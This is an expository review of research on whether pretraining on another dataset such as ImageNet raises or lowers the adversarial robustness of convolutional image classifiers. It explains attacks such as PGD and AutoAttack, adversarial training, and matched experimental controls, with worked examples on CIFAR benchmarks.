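# Pretraining on a different dataset and the adversarial robustness of convolutional networks

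## Adversarial robustness, pretraining and the comparison that is needed

The adversarial robustness of an image classifier is its ability to keep classifying images correctly after someone has altered them slightly to make it fail. Pretraining means training a network on one set of images before training it on the set used for the task. Researchers disagree about how pretraining affects robustness. Some report that pretraining on a different dataset makes a network harder to fool, others that it passes on weaknesses, and others that more data or more careful training would help as much without pretraining. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

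Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which process data on a grid, such as the pixels of an image. They use filters, small blocks of numbers (weights) that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results, so a filter responds to the same pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to their outputs. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grid. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct label.

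Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, a pooling step after each, and a layer of 1,024 units that combined the results. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When the team altered the same images with a simple one-step attack, its accuracy fell to 6.4%.

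### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early report of the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that changes people could hardly perceive made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on different images, to misclassify the image.

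An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Take an image $x$ that a classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and write $g_k(z)$ for the score that the classifier gives to class $k$ on an image $z$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if it is a valid image and

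$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon .$$

The first condition means the highest score now belongs to a wrong class. The second means the distance $d$ between the two images is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation limit. Most of the experiments on pretraining measure distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value.

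Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which papers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by up to eight steps at once.

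*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why many tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of the 3,072 input values by a weight of size 0.01, positive for some and negative for others, and adds the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255, and lowers every other value by the same amount, shifts the sum by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift it by about 0.02. In general, the attacker's shift is $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

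Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks, though not simple sums, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. One of their experiments on handwritten digits fits this account. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

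### Training against an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, which some papers call "adversarial accuracy", is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Adversarial training, the standard way to raise robust accuracy, means training on adversarial examples that an attack generates against the network as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another. For a training set of $n$ images it becomes

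$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x_i$ the $i$-th image and $y_i$ its correct label. $\delta_i$ is the change to that image, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the perturbation limit, and $L$ is the loss, which the sum averages over all the images. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The defender chooses weights that minimize the average loss under those changes. Ordinary training is the special case in which every $\delta_i$ is zero.

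No practical method solves the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, for an image $x$ with label $y$, repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases, and the function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of that rate. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ returns any value outside the permitted range to its nearest edge. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a maximum change of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value that starts at 120, and whose gradient stays positive, goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128,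 and the projection then holds it at 128.

The one-step attack on the digits was Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which is simpler than PGD and takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that training with it works poorly at large perturbation limits, because the network overfits to the narrow set of examples the method produces and has no resistance to PGD. PGD's extra steps require more computation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial training on pretrained networks, estimates that training with a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

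Adversarial training also costs clean accuracy. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the error under attack into two parts. The natural error covers the images that the network already gets wrong. The boundary error covers those that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where a permitted change can tip them into another class. Their training method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each part:

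$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's set of class probabilities for the clean image and $f(x')$ is the set for the altered one. The first term, the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$, penalizes wrong answers on clean images. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes differences between the two sets of probabilities. The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original paper) sets the balance between the terms. With the architecture and data fixed, Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

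### Why a stronger attack can lower the figure

Establishing a network's true robust accuracy would require showing, for each image counted as robust, that no permitted change fools the network. An attack only searches for such a change and may miss one that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

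Running PGD for more steps does not always improve the search. Croce and Hein traced its failures to two of its usual ingredients, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss often stops rising after a few steps, well below its maximum. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it moves this probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust when it isn't.

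AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which begins with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, so rescaling the scores does not change it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

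Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD and 0.00% under the other version.

A stronger attack can also change which of two networks looks more robust. On a dataset of flower photographs, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared a pretrained network with one that had no pretraining, in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. The network without pretraining scored much higher under a ten-step PGD attack, with 55.96% against 27.86%. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, it scored lower at the same perturbation limit, with 3.48% against 11.35%, so the PGD result alone would have been misleading about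 pretraining on that dataset.

AutoAttack also gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Accordingly, RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defences, lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which takes other attacks into account, for each defence (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

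### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the datasets

Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the target dataset, which contains images for the task the network will be tested on. In pretraining, the network is first trained on a source dataset, which is usually much larger. This is useful because labelled images for a particular task are often scarce, and a pretrained network needs less further training.

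To adapt a pretrained network, researchers replace its final classification layer, which fits the classes of the source dataset, with a new, randomly initialized one. They keep the other layers, called the backbone. In full fine-tuning, they train every weight on the target dataset, often with a smaller learning rate for the backbone. In linear probing, which some papers call "partial fine-tuning", they train only the new layer, so the network keeps the pretrained features and any weaknesses in them. Full fine-tuning can change those features, so it can remove weaknesses or reduce robustness gained in pretraining.

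Pretraining and fine-tuning can each be standard or adversarial. Standard pretraining uses unaltered source images, and adversarial pretraining applies the min-max objective to the source dataset. Almost all publicly available pretrained networks used standard pretraining, as *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) points out. Early on, Goodfellow and colleagues listed pretraining among the general-purpose techniques that do not much reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

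CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 recur throughout this literature, usually as targets with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. The usual source is ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers commonly feed to networks at 224×224 pixels. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels to match the CIFAR images. Several studies add smaller and more specialised targets, such as photographs of pets, flowers, cars or aircraft.

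### Four combinations and their controls

Pretraining and fine-tuning can each be standard or adversarial, which gives four combinations. Zhang, Sang and colleagues sorted earlier work in much the same way, by the stage at which each team used adversarial training. To find out what pretraining contributed in any of the four, an experimenter needs a control network trained from scratch with the same objective as the fine-tuning.

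| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | From-scratch control | A study of this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Standard training | Zhang, Sang and colleagues |
| Adversarial | Standard | Standard training | *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) |
| Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial training | Ngnawé and colleagues |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial training | Hendrycks and colleagues |

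The control must also match the pretrained network in architecture, target data, training objective and attack. Architecture matters because larger networks gain more from adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against PGD, it gave the same answer to every image. If one network had more target images than the other, the comparison would also measure the effect of the extra images. The objective's settings must match too, since changing only the weight $\beta$ in TRADES can move robust accuracy by more than 20 points. The flower photographs show that the choice of attack can also affect the result. Training time need not be equal, because the pretrained network starts with an advantage, but the control should be stopped at its own best point, since networks can overfit badly in adversarial training.

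An invented example shows what goes wrong without the right control. Suppose that the robust accuracies of four networks, identical in architecture and tested with the same attack, are these:

| | Standard training on the target | Adversarial training on the target |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0% | 50% |
| After pretraining | 5% | 47% |

Only comparisons down a column measure the effect of pretraining. Comparisons along a row measure adversarial training, and diagonal ones mix the two. For example, a team that wants to promote pretraining might compare its pretrained and adversarially fine-tuned network (47%) with an ordinary network trained from scratch (0%) and report a gain of 47 points. The matched control, a network adversarially trained from scratch, reaches 50%, so pretraining lowered robustness by three points and the whole gain came from adversarial training on the target. A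 sceptical team might compare a pretrained network with standard fine-tuning (5%) to the adversarially trained network from scratch (50%) and report that pretraining lowers robustness by 45 points. The matched control here is the ordinary network trained from scratch, at 0%, so pretraining raised robustness by five points.

Some studies test only pretrained networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 pretrained backbones and 1,440 training configurations, so it can rank types of pretraining, but it cannot show whether any of them beats training from scratch. The main experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues also lack a comparison with training from scratch.

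Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning*, used a fuller design. They combined each of three starting points (no pretraining, standard pretraining and adversarial pretraining) with standard and adversarial fine-tuning, of either the final layers or the whole network. Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. With that held constant, their best single form of adversarial pretraining added 3.83 percentage points over adversarial training from scratch on CIFAR-10. But the pretraining images in those experiments also came from CIFAR-10, with tasks such as predicting how far an image had been rotated in place of the usual labels, so the gain doesn't show what a different dataset would add.

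## The case for adversarial pretraining: the 2019 study

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced adversarial pretraining in 2019. The argument for it is that a network needs more images to learn to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images, and CIFAR-10 may not contain enough. Images from a different dataset can make up part of the shortage. A network that undergoes adversarial training on a large source dataset should therefore become more robust on a small target dataset than one that trains on the target alone. In their experiment, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 57.4%.

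### Why robustness may take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust classification can take far more data than ordinary classification. Their main proof concerns a deliberately simple kind of data. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, with a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An unknown list of numbers, $\theta^\star$, is the mean of the positive class, and $-\theta^\star$ is the mean of the negative class. An example is the mean of its class plus random noise:

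$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The entries of $g$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The entries of $\theta^\star$ have a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

One labelled example is then enough for ordinary classification. Multiplying the example $x$ by its label $y$ gives a list of weights, $w = yx$. The classifier labels any new example $x'$ by the sign of the score $\langle w, x'\rangle$, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of $x'$. With high probability, this classifier is wrong on at most 1% of new examples.

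Now suppose that an attacker may change each number by up to a small constant $\varepsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the average of $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples gives a classifier with at most 1% error under attack once $n$ reaches some multiple of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. They also proved that if $n$ is below some multiple of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost one half, about the same as always giving the same answer. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, while ordinary classification needs only one example.

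A calculation shows where the extra requirement comes from. Let each example have 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR image, let every entry of $\theta^\star$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\sigma$ be 3.7. For new examples of the positive class, the score of a classifier built from one example averages about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 790, so its sign is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 3.06. An attacker who may change each number in a new example by 0.5 can exploit all the weights at once, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples. This lowers the score by 0.5 × 3.06 × 3,072, or about 4,700, and makes it negative for about 98% of examples. Building the classifier from the average of ten examples cancels much of the noise. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 1,900, the score's standard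 deviation falls to about 320, and the classifier withstands the attack on more than 99% of examples.

The requirement applies to every learning algorithm, because a small sample leaves too much uncertainty about $\theta^\star$. Given the sample, the learner's best prediction for new positive examples is a normal distribution centred on some point $\bar z$, and for new negative examples the same distribution centred on $-\bar z$. With few examples, every entry of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both distributions are then centred at zero, and the learner cannot tell which class an altered example came from.

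The theorem describes how the requirement grows with $d$, and it doesn't give a number for real images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) restates it for tasks where ordinary classification takes about $n_0$ examples instead of one. Robust learning then fails if

$$n \le n_0\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}.$$

A CIFAR image has $d$ = 3,072, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 and $8\log d$ is about 64. The right-hand side is therefore below $n_0$ even with $\varepsilon$ as large as 1, and for images of this size, this version of the bound requires no more data than ordinary learning does.

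The result also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every number is $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier can first round each number to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robustness. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

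Their experiments are better evidence about photographs than the theorem is. When they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD, it learned to classify every training image correctly even under attack, but it reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was in robustness to the attack. They also trained networks on increasingly large subsets of a dataset of house numbers, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A shortage of training images would explain both findings, although the gap on CIFAR-10 could also come partly from a training method that overfits.

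### What a different dataset could add

The proof assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge of $\theta^\star$. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm with prior information about $\theta^\star$ could do better than the bound allows. They suggested that building more prior information into networks might make them more robust. Pretraining is one way to supply it.

Pretraining should help more when the two datasets are more alike. In the numerical example, suppose the learner has unlimited labelled data from a second source, whose class means also consist of $+1$s and $-1$s but match $\theta^\star$ in only 90% of positions. The learner can work out these means exactly and use them as weights. On target examples, the score then averages 0.8 × 3,072, or about 2,460, and the attacker can lower it by 0.5 × 3,072, or about 1,540. The remaining 920 is more than four standard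 deviations above zero, so the classifier is robust without seeing any target data. If the means match in only 70% of positions, the score averages about 1,230 and the same attack makes it negative for most examples.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for unlabelled images a year after the study by Hendrycks and colleagues. In its theoretical models, unlabelled data from another domain substantially improve robust accuracy if the two domains are not too different or share some hidden structure, such as the same few informative features. In its experiments, adding easily generated unlabelled images to the training data also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

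ImageNet differs from the second source in the example because most of its 1,000 classes have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, so class means cannot carry over. The backbone's features, such as detectors of edges, textures and parts, might still carry over. The mismatch in labels may matter less than it seems. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that in Schmidt and colleagues' model, with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier takes hardly more labels than learning an ordinary one. This suggests that robust learning mainly needs more information about the images themselves, though the unlabelled data in that result come from the target distribution.

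Hendrycks and colleagues also gave reasons to expect adversarial pretraining to fail. Most proposed defences had already broken under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of 100% on training images but only 45.8% on test images. If robustness transfers so poorly within one dataset, it might not transfer to another at all. Kaiming He and colleagues had also recently argued that ImageNet pretraining mostly just speeds up training.

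### The experiment

The source dataset was the 32×32 version of ImageNet, which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*. It keeps all of ImageNet's classes and images. According to *ASP* (2023), a paper on selecting smaller datasets for experiments, it has 1.28 million training images, about 26 times as many as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

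Hendrycks and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times as many filters in most layers as the basic design. They pretrained it to sort ImageNet images, altered by an untargeted PGD attack, into their 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. Earlier teams training on ImageNet had mostly used targeted attacks, which push the image towards one particular wrong class.

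The team then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs, or passes through the training set, with a small learning rate of 0.001. They trained the control adversarially from scratch for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and gradually fell. The attack used ten steps in training and twenty in testing, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The results, in percent, were as follows.

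| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

The second and third rows show the matched comparison. Under attack, the pretrained network correctly classified 5,740 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,160 more than the control's 4,580. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 3,350 images, 920 more than the control's 2,430. On clean images, it got 20 fewer right than the control on CIFAR-10 and 10 more on CIFAR-100.

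Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from a lower boundary error, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly until someone alters them. The measured boundary error fell from 41.5% (87.3 minus 45.8) to 29.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 34.8% to 25.7% on CIFAR-100. The argument implies this result if ordinary accuracy needs fewer images than robustness does and the target dataset already has enough of them. Pretraining also increased robustness without reducing clean accuracy, whereas raising the weight $\beta$ in TRADES increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy.

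Chance in the choice of test images cannot account for gains of this size. For a proportion $p$ measured on $N$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is about 0.5 percentage points for each of the CIFAR-10 figures. Even if the errors in the two figures are independent, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.7 points, against a gain of 11.6. For CIFAR-100 it is about 0.6 points, against a gain of 9.2. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no spread between repeated training runs in this experiment, but it is probably small. *Make Some Noise* (2022), a study of cheaper adversarial training, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack and a limit of 8/255, and the robust accuracies of its runs had a spread of about 0.2 points.

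The control is a more serious concern. Its two CIFAR-10 figures, 87.3% and 45.8%, are the same as those Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new one. If they reused those figures, the two networks differed in more than pretraining. Mądry and colleagues used a slightly different wide residual network and a seven-step training attack, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists their training as 200 epochs without early stopping. The CIFAR-100 control cannot have come from their paper, which has no CIFAR-100 results, and the gain from pretraining on that dataset was nearly as large. In both cases, though, the control trained on the target dataset for at least 20 times as many epochs as the pretrained network, so it had far more opportunity to overfit.

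Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that adversarial pretraining could also save time, because fine-tuning takes few epochs. It saves time only for people who reuse a network that someone else has pretrained, because four passes through the source dataset involve about as many images as all 100 epochs of the control on CIFAR-10.

The same paper reports that pretraining helps when some training labels are wrong or some classes are rare, and that it makes a network's confidence estimates more accurate. Those experiments involved no attacks, so they are not evidence about adversarial robustness.

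### Which parts of the pretraining mattered

ImageNet includes many animals and vehicles, so pretraining might have helped only by giving the network more examples of CIFAR-10's classes. To check, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes, most of them dog breeds, and repeated the pretraining. For this test they used a smaller network, a Wide ResNet 40-2, which has more layers but far fewer filters. Robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 1.04 points lower than for the same network pretrained on all 1,000 classes.

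A difference that small could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.7 points. Removing the classes also took away roughly 15% of the source images, which might have lowered robust accuracy by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the benefit does not rely on images related to CIFAR-10, and that training on more natural images is enough to increase robustness. The test supports the first conclusion well, although they acknowledged that one could choose the related classes differently. It is weaker evidence for the second, because they did not vary the number of source images apart from this removal. They also did not report results for the smaller network trained from scratch, so the size of the gain for that architecture is unknown.

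In another test, the researchers kept the pretrained backbone fixed and adversarially trained only the last layer. For CIFAR-10, that layer has 6,410 trainable parameters: a weight for each pairing of the 640 features with the 10 classes, and a bias for each class. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100.

| | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 45.8% | 24.3% |
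| Adversarial pretraining, last layer tuned | 46.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial pretraining, whole network tuned | 57.4% | 33.5% |

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that tuning only the last layer beat the previous best result. The 0.8-point margin on CIFAR-10 is about one standard error, so it is safer to call the results equal there, but the 1.8-point margin on CIFAR-100 is nearly three standard errors. Even a tie is striking, because the backbone had never trained on a CIFAR image. Its features must have kept much of their resistance to attack when the data changed, since tuning 6,410 parameters on top of fragile features could hardly have produced this result. Tuning the whole network added another 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100, so most of the advantage over the control appeared only when the pretrained features could adapt to the target images.

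The study's evidence on the type of pretraining is much weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues state in a single sentence that pretraining with targeted attacks, or with no attacks, "does not provide substantial robustness". They give no figures and do not describe the fine-tuning that followed. Results for a network with standard pretraining and the same adversarial fine-tuning would have shown how much of the 11.6 points came from the attacks during pretraining and how much from the extra images.

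The result for targeted attacks has some outside support. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training with untargeted attacks gave higher robust accuracy than training with targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ImageNet contains many similar classes, and the easiest mistakes to cause are between them. An untargeted attack can make a network mistake one breed of terrier for another, while a targeted attack may have to make it mistake the terrier for a teapot. If the targeted attack fails, the network learns little about its nearest decision boundaries.

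### Stronger attacks on the pretrained network

A twenty-step attack is a modest test, and Mosbach and colleagues had just shown that such tests can greatly overstate robustness. They ran PGD against several defences with different step sizes, more steps and many random restarts. Each restart begins the attack from another random point within the perturbation limit, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. One network for handwritten digits had a robust accuracy of 70.6% under the usual settings and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts with larger steps. Another network had been pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with a defence called adversarial logit pairing, and its robust accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Networks with ordinary adversarial training on the digits lost far less, and one fell from 95.2% to 88.0%.

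Hendrycks and colleagues included two stronger tests of their CIFAR-10 network. With 100 steps and no restarts, its robust accuracy was 57.2%, 0.2 points lower than with twenty steps. Marius Mosbach independently tested it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 steps per image, and measured 52.9%, 4.5 points lower than with twenty steps. The same attack had shown other defences to be almost worthless, so most of this network's robustness was real, at least against attacks that follow the gradient.

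Mosbach's test used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so the 52.9% figure is less precise than the others. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 49.8% to 56.0%. Some of the 4.5-point drop could therefore reflect which images were in the sample, especially as the paper does not give the network's accuracy on those 1,000 images under the weaker attack. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the full test set and got 54.92%, which is inside that interval.

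The control was never tested against the stronger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the pretrained network's 52.9% under that attack with the control's 45.8% under twenty steps and no restarts, and reported a 7.1-point lead for pretraining. The standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 10 points. Because the control had the easier test, the comparison is biased against pretraining. The *cifar10 challenge* (2017), a public contest to attack an adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released, suggests the size of the bias. That network scored 47.04% under a twenty-step attack and 45.21% after ten restarts, a loss of 1.8 points. If the control lost as much, its robust accuracy would be about 44.0% and pretraining's lead about 8.9 points, and the 990 further restarts and longer runs in Mosbach's test could only have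 widened that lead.

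## The case against ordinary pretraining: inherited vulnerability

People who use pretraining usually download a network trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs and fine-tune it on unaltered target images. Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared this approach with standard training from scratch and concluded that the fine-tuned network inherits weaknesses from the pretrained one. On CIFAR-10, their network trained from scratch had a robust accuracy of 57.33% under a PGD attack, while the fine-tuned one had 1.34%.

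### The comparison with training from scratch

The study, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, covered seven target datasets. The main comparison used a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry the input of each block of layers past it. For each dataset, one network started from ImageNet weights and another with the same architecture from random weights. Both then trained on unaltered target images, so the second network is the matched control for standard pretraining with standard fine-tuning.

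The perturbation limit for the CIFAR-10 figures was 0.5, which must be on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could turn every image the same grey, and no network could classify more than 10% of the test images correctly. On the 0 to 255 scale, the attacker could change each colour value by at most half a step, which is a sixteenth of the usual 8/255 and too small for an ordinary image file to record exactly.

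At a limit of 2/255, the accuracy of the network trained from scratch also fell to about 1%. That network withstood changes of half a step on more than half of the test images, but changes of two steps on almost none. The pretrained network withstood even half a step on almost none, so pretraining made an already fragile network more fragile. At 8/255, pretraining would not have been able to reduce robust accuracy further, since ordinary training from scratch gave 0.0% at that limit in the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues. The finding matters mainly as evidence about what a network inherits from its pretraining.

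The flower photographs were an exception, because the pretrained network withstood AutoAttack better than its control did. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network's low accuracy under attack is more certain than its control's high accuracy, which a stronger attack might also have lowered.

### Non-robust features

Zhang, Sang and colleagues attributed the loss of robustness to non-robust features that the network acquires on ImageNet and keeps. The term comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from an image. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. In a slightly simplified form of their definition, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

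$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change within the perturbation limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that every image of one class contains the same faint pattern, which raises half of the 3,072 colour values by 0.5 steps and lowers the others by 0.5. Images of the other class contain the reverse pattern. The rest of each image is random variation with a standard deviation of 10 steps, so nobody could see the pattern. The feature is the average of all the values, after reversing the sign of those that the first class's pattern lowers. Averaging cancels most of the random variation, so $y\,f(x)$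 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. The feature's sign gives the right class for 99.7% of images.

An attacker who knows the pattern can push every value the other way, which lowers the mean to $0.5 - \varepsilon$. With a limit of a quarter of a step, the feature still gives the right class for about 92% of images, but with a limit of one step, it gives the wrong class for 99.7% of them. Whether a feature is robust thus depends on the perturbation limit. A pattern 20 steps strong would still give the right class under an attack at 8/255.

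Ilyas and colleagues showed that real networks use features of this kind. They altered training images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to other classes, then relabelled each image with its newly assigned class. Nearly all of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the small changes must have carried information about the classes.

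According to this argument, standard training on ImageNet favors any feature that helps with unaltered photographs, so the backbone learns fragile features as well as sturdy ones. Fine-tuning starts from that backbone. If a fragile feature also helps with the unaltered target images, standard fine-tuning does not penalize it, and an attacker can exploit it in the new task.

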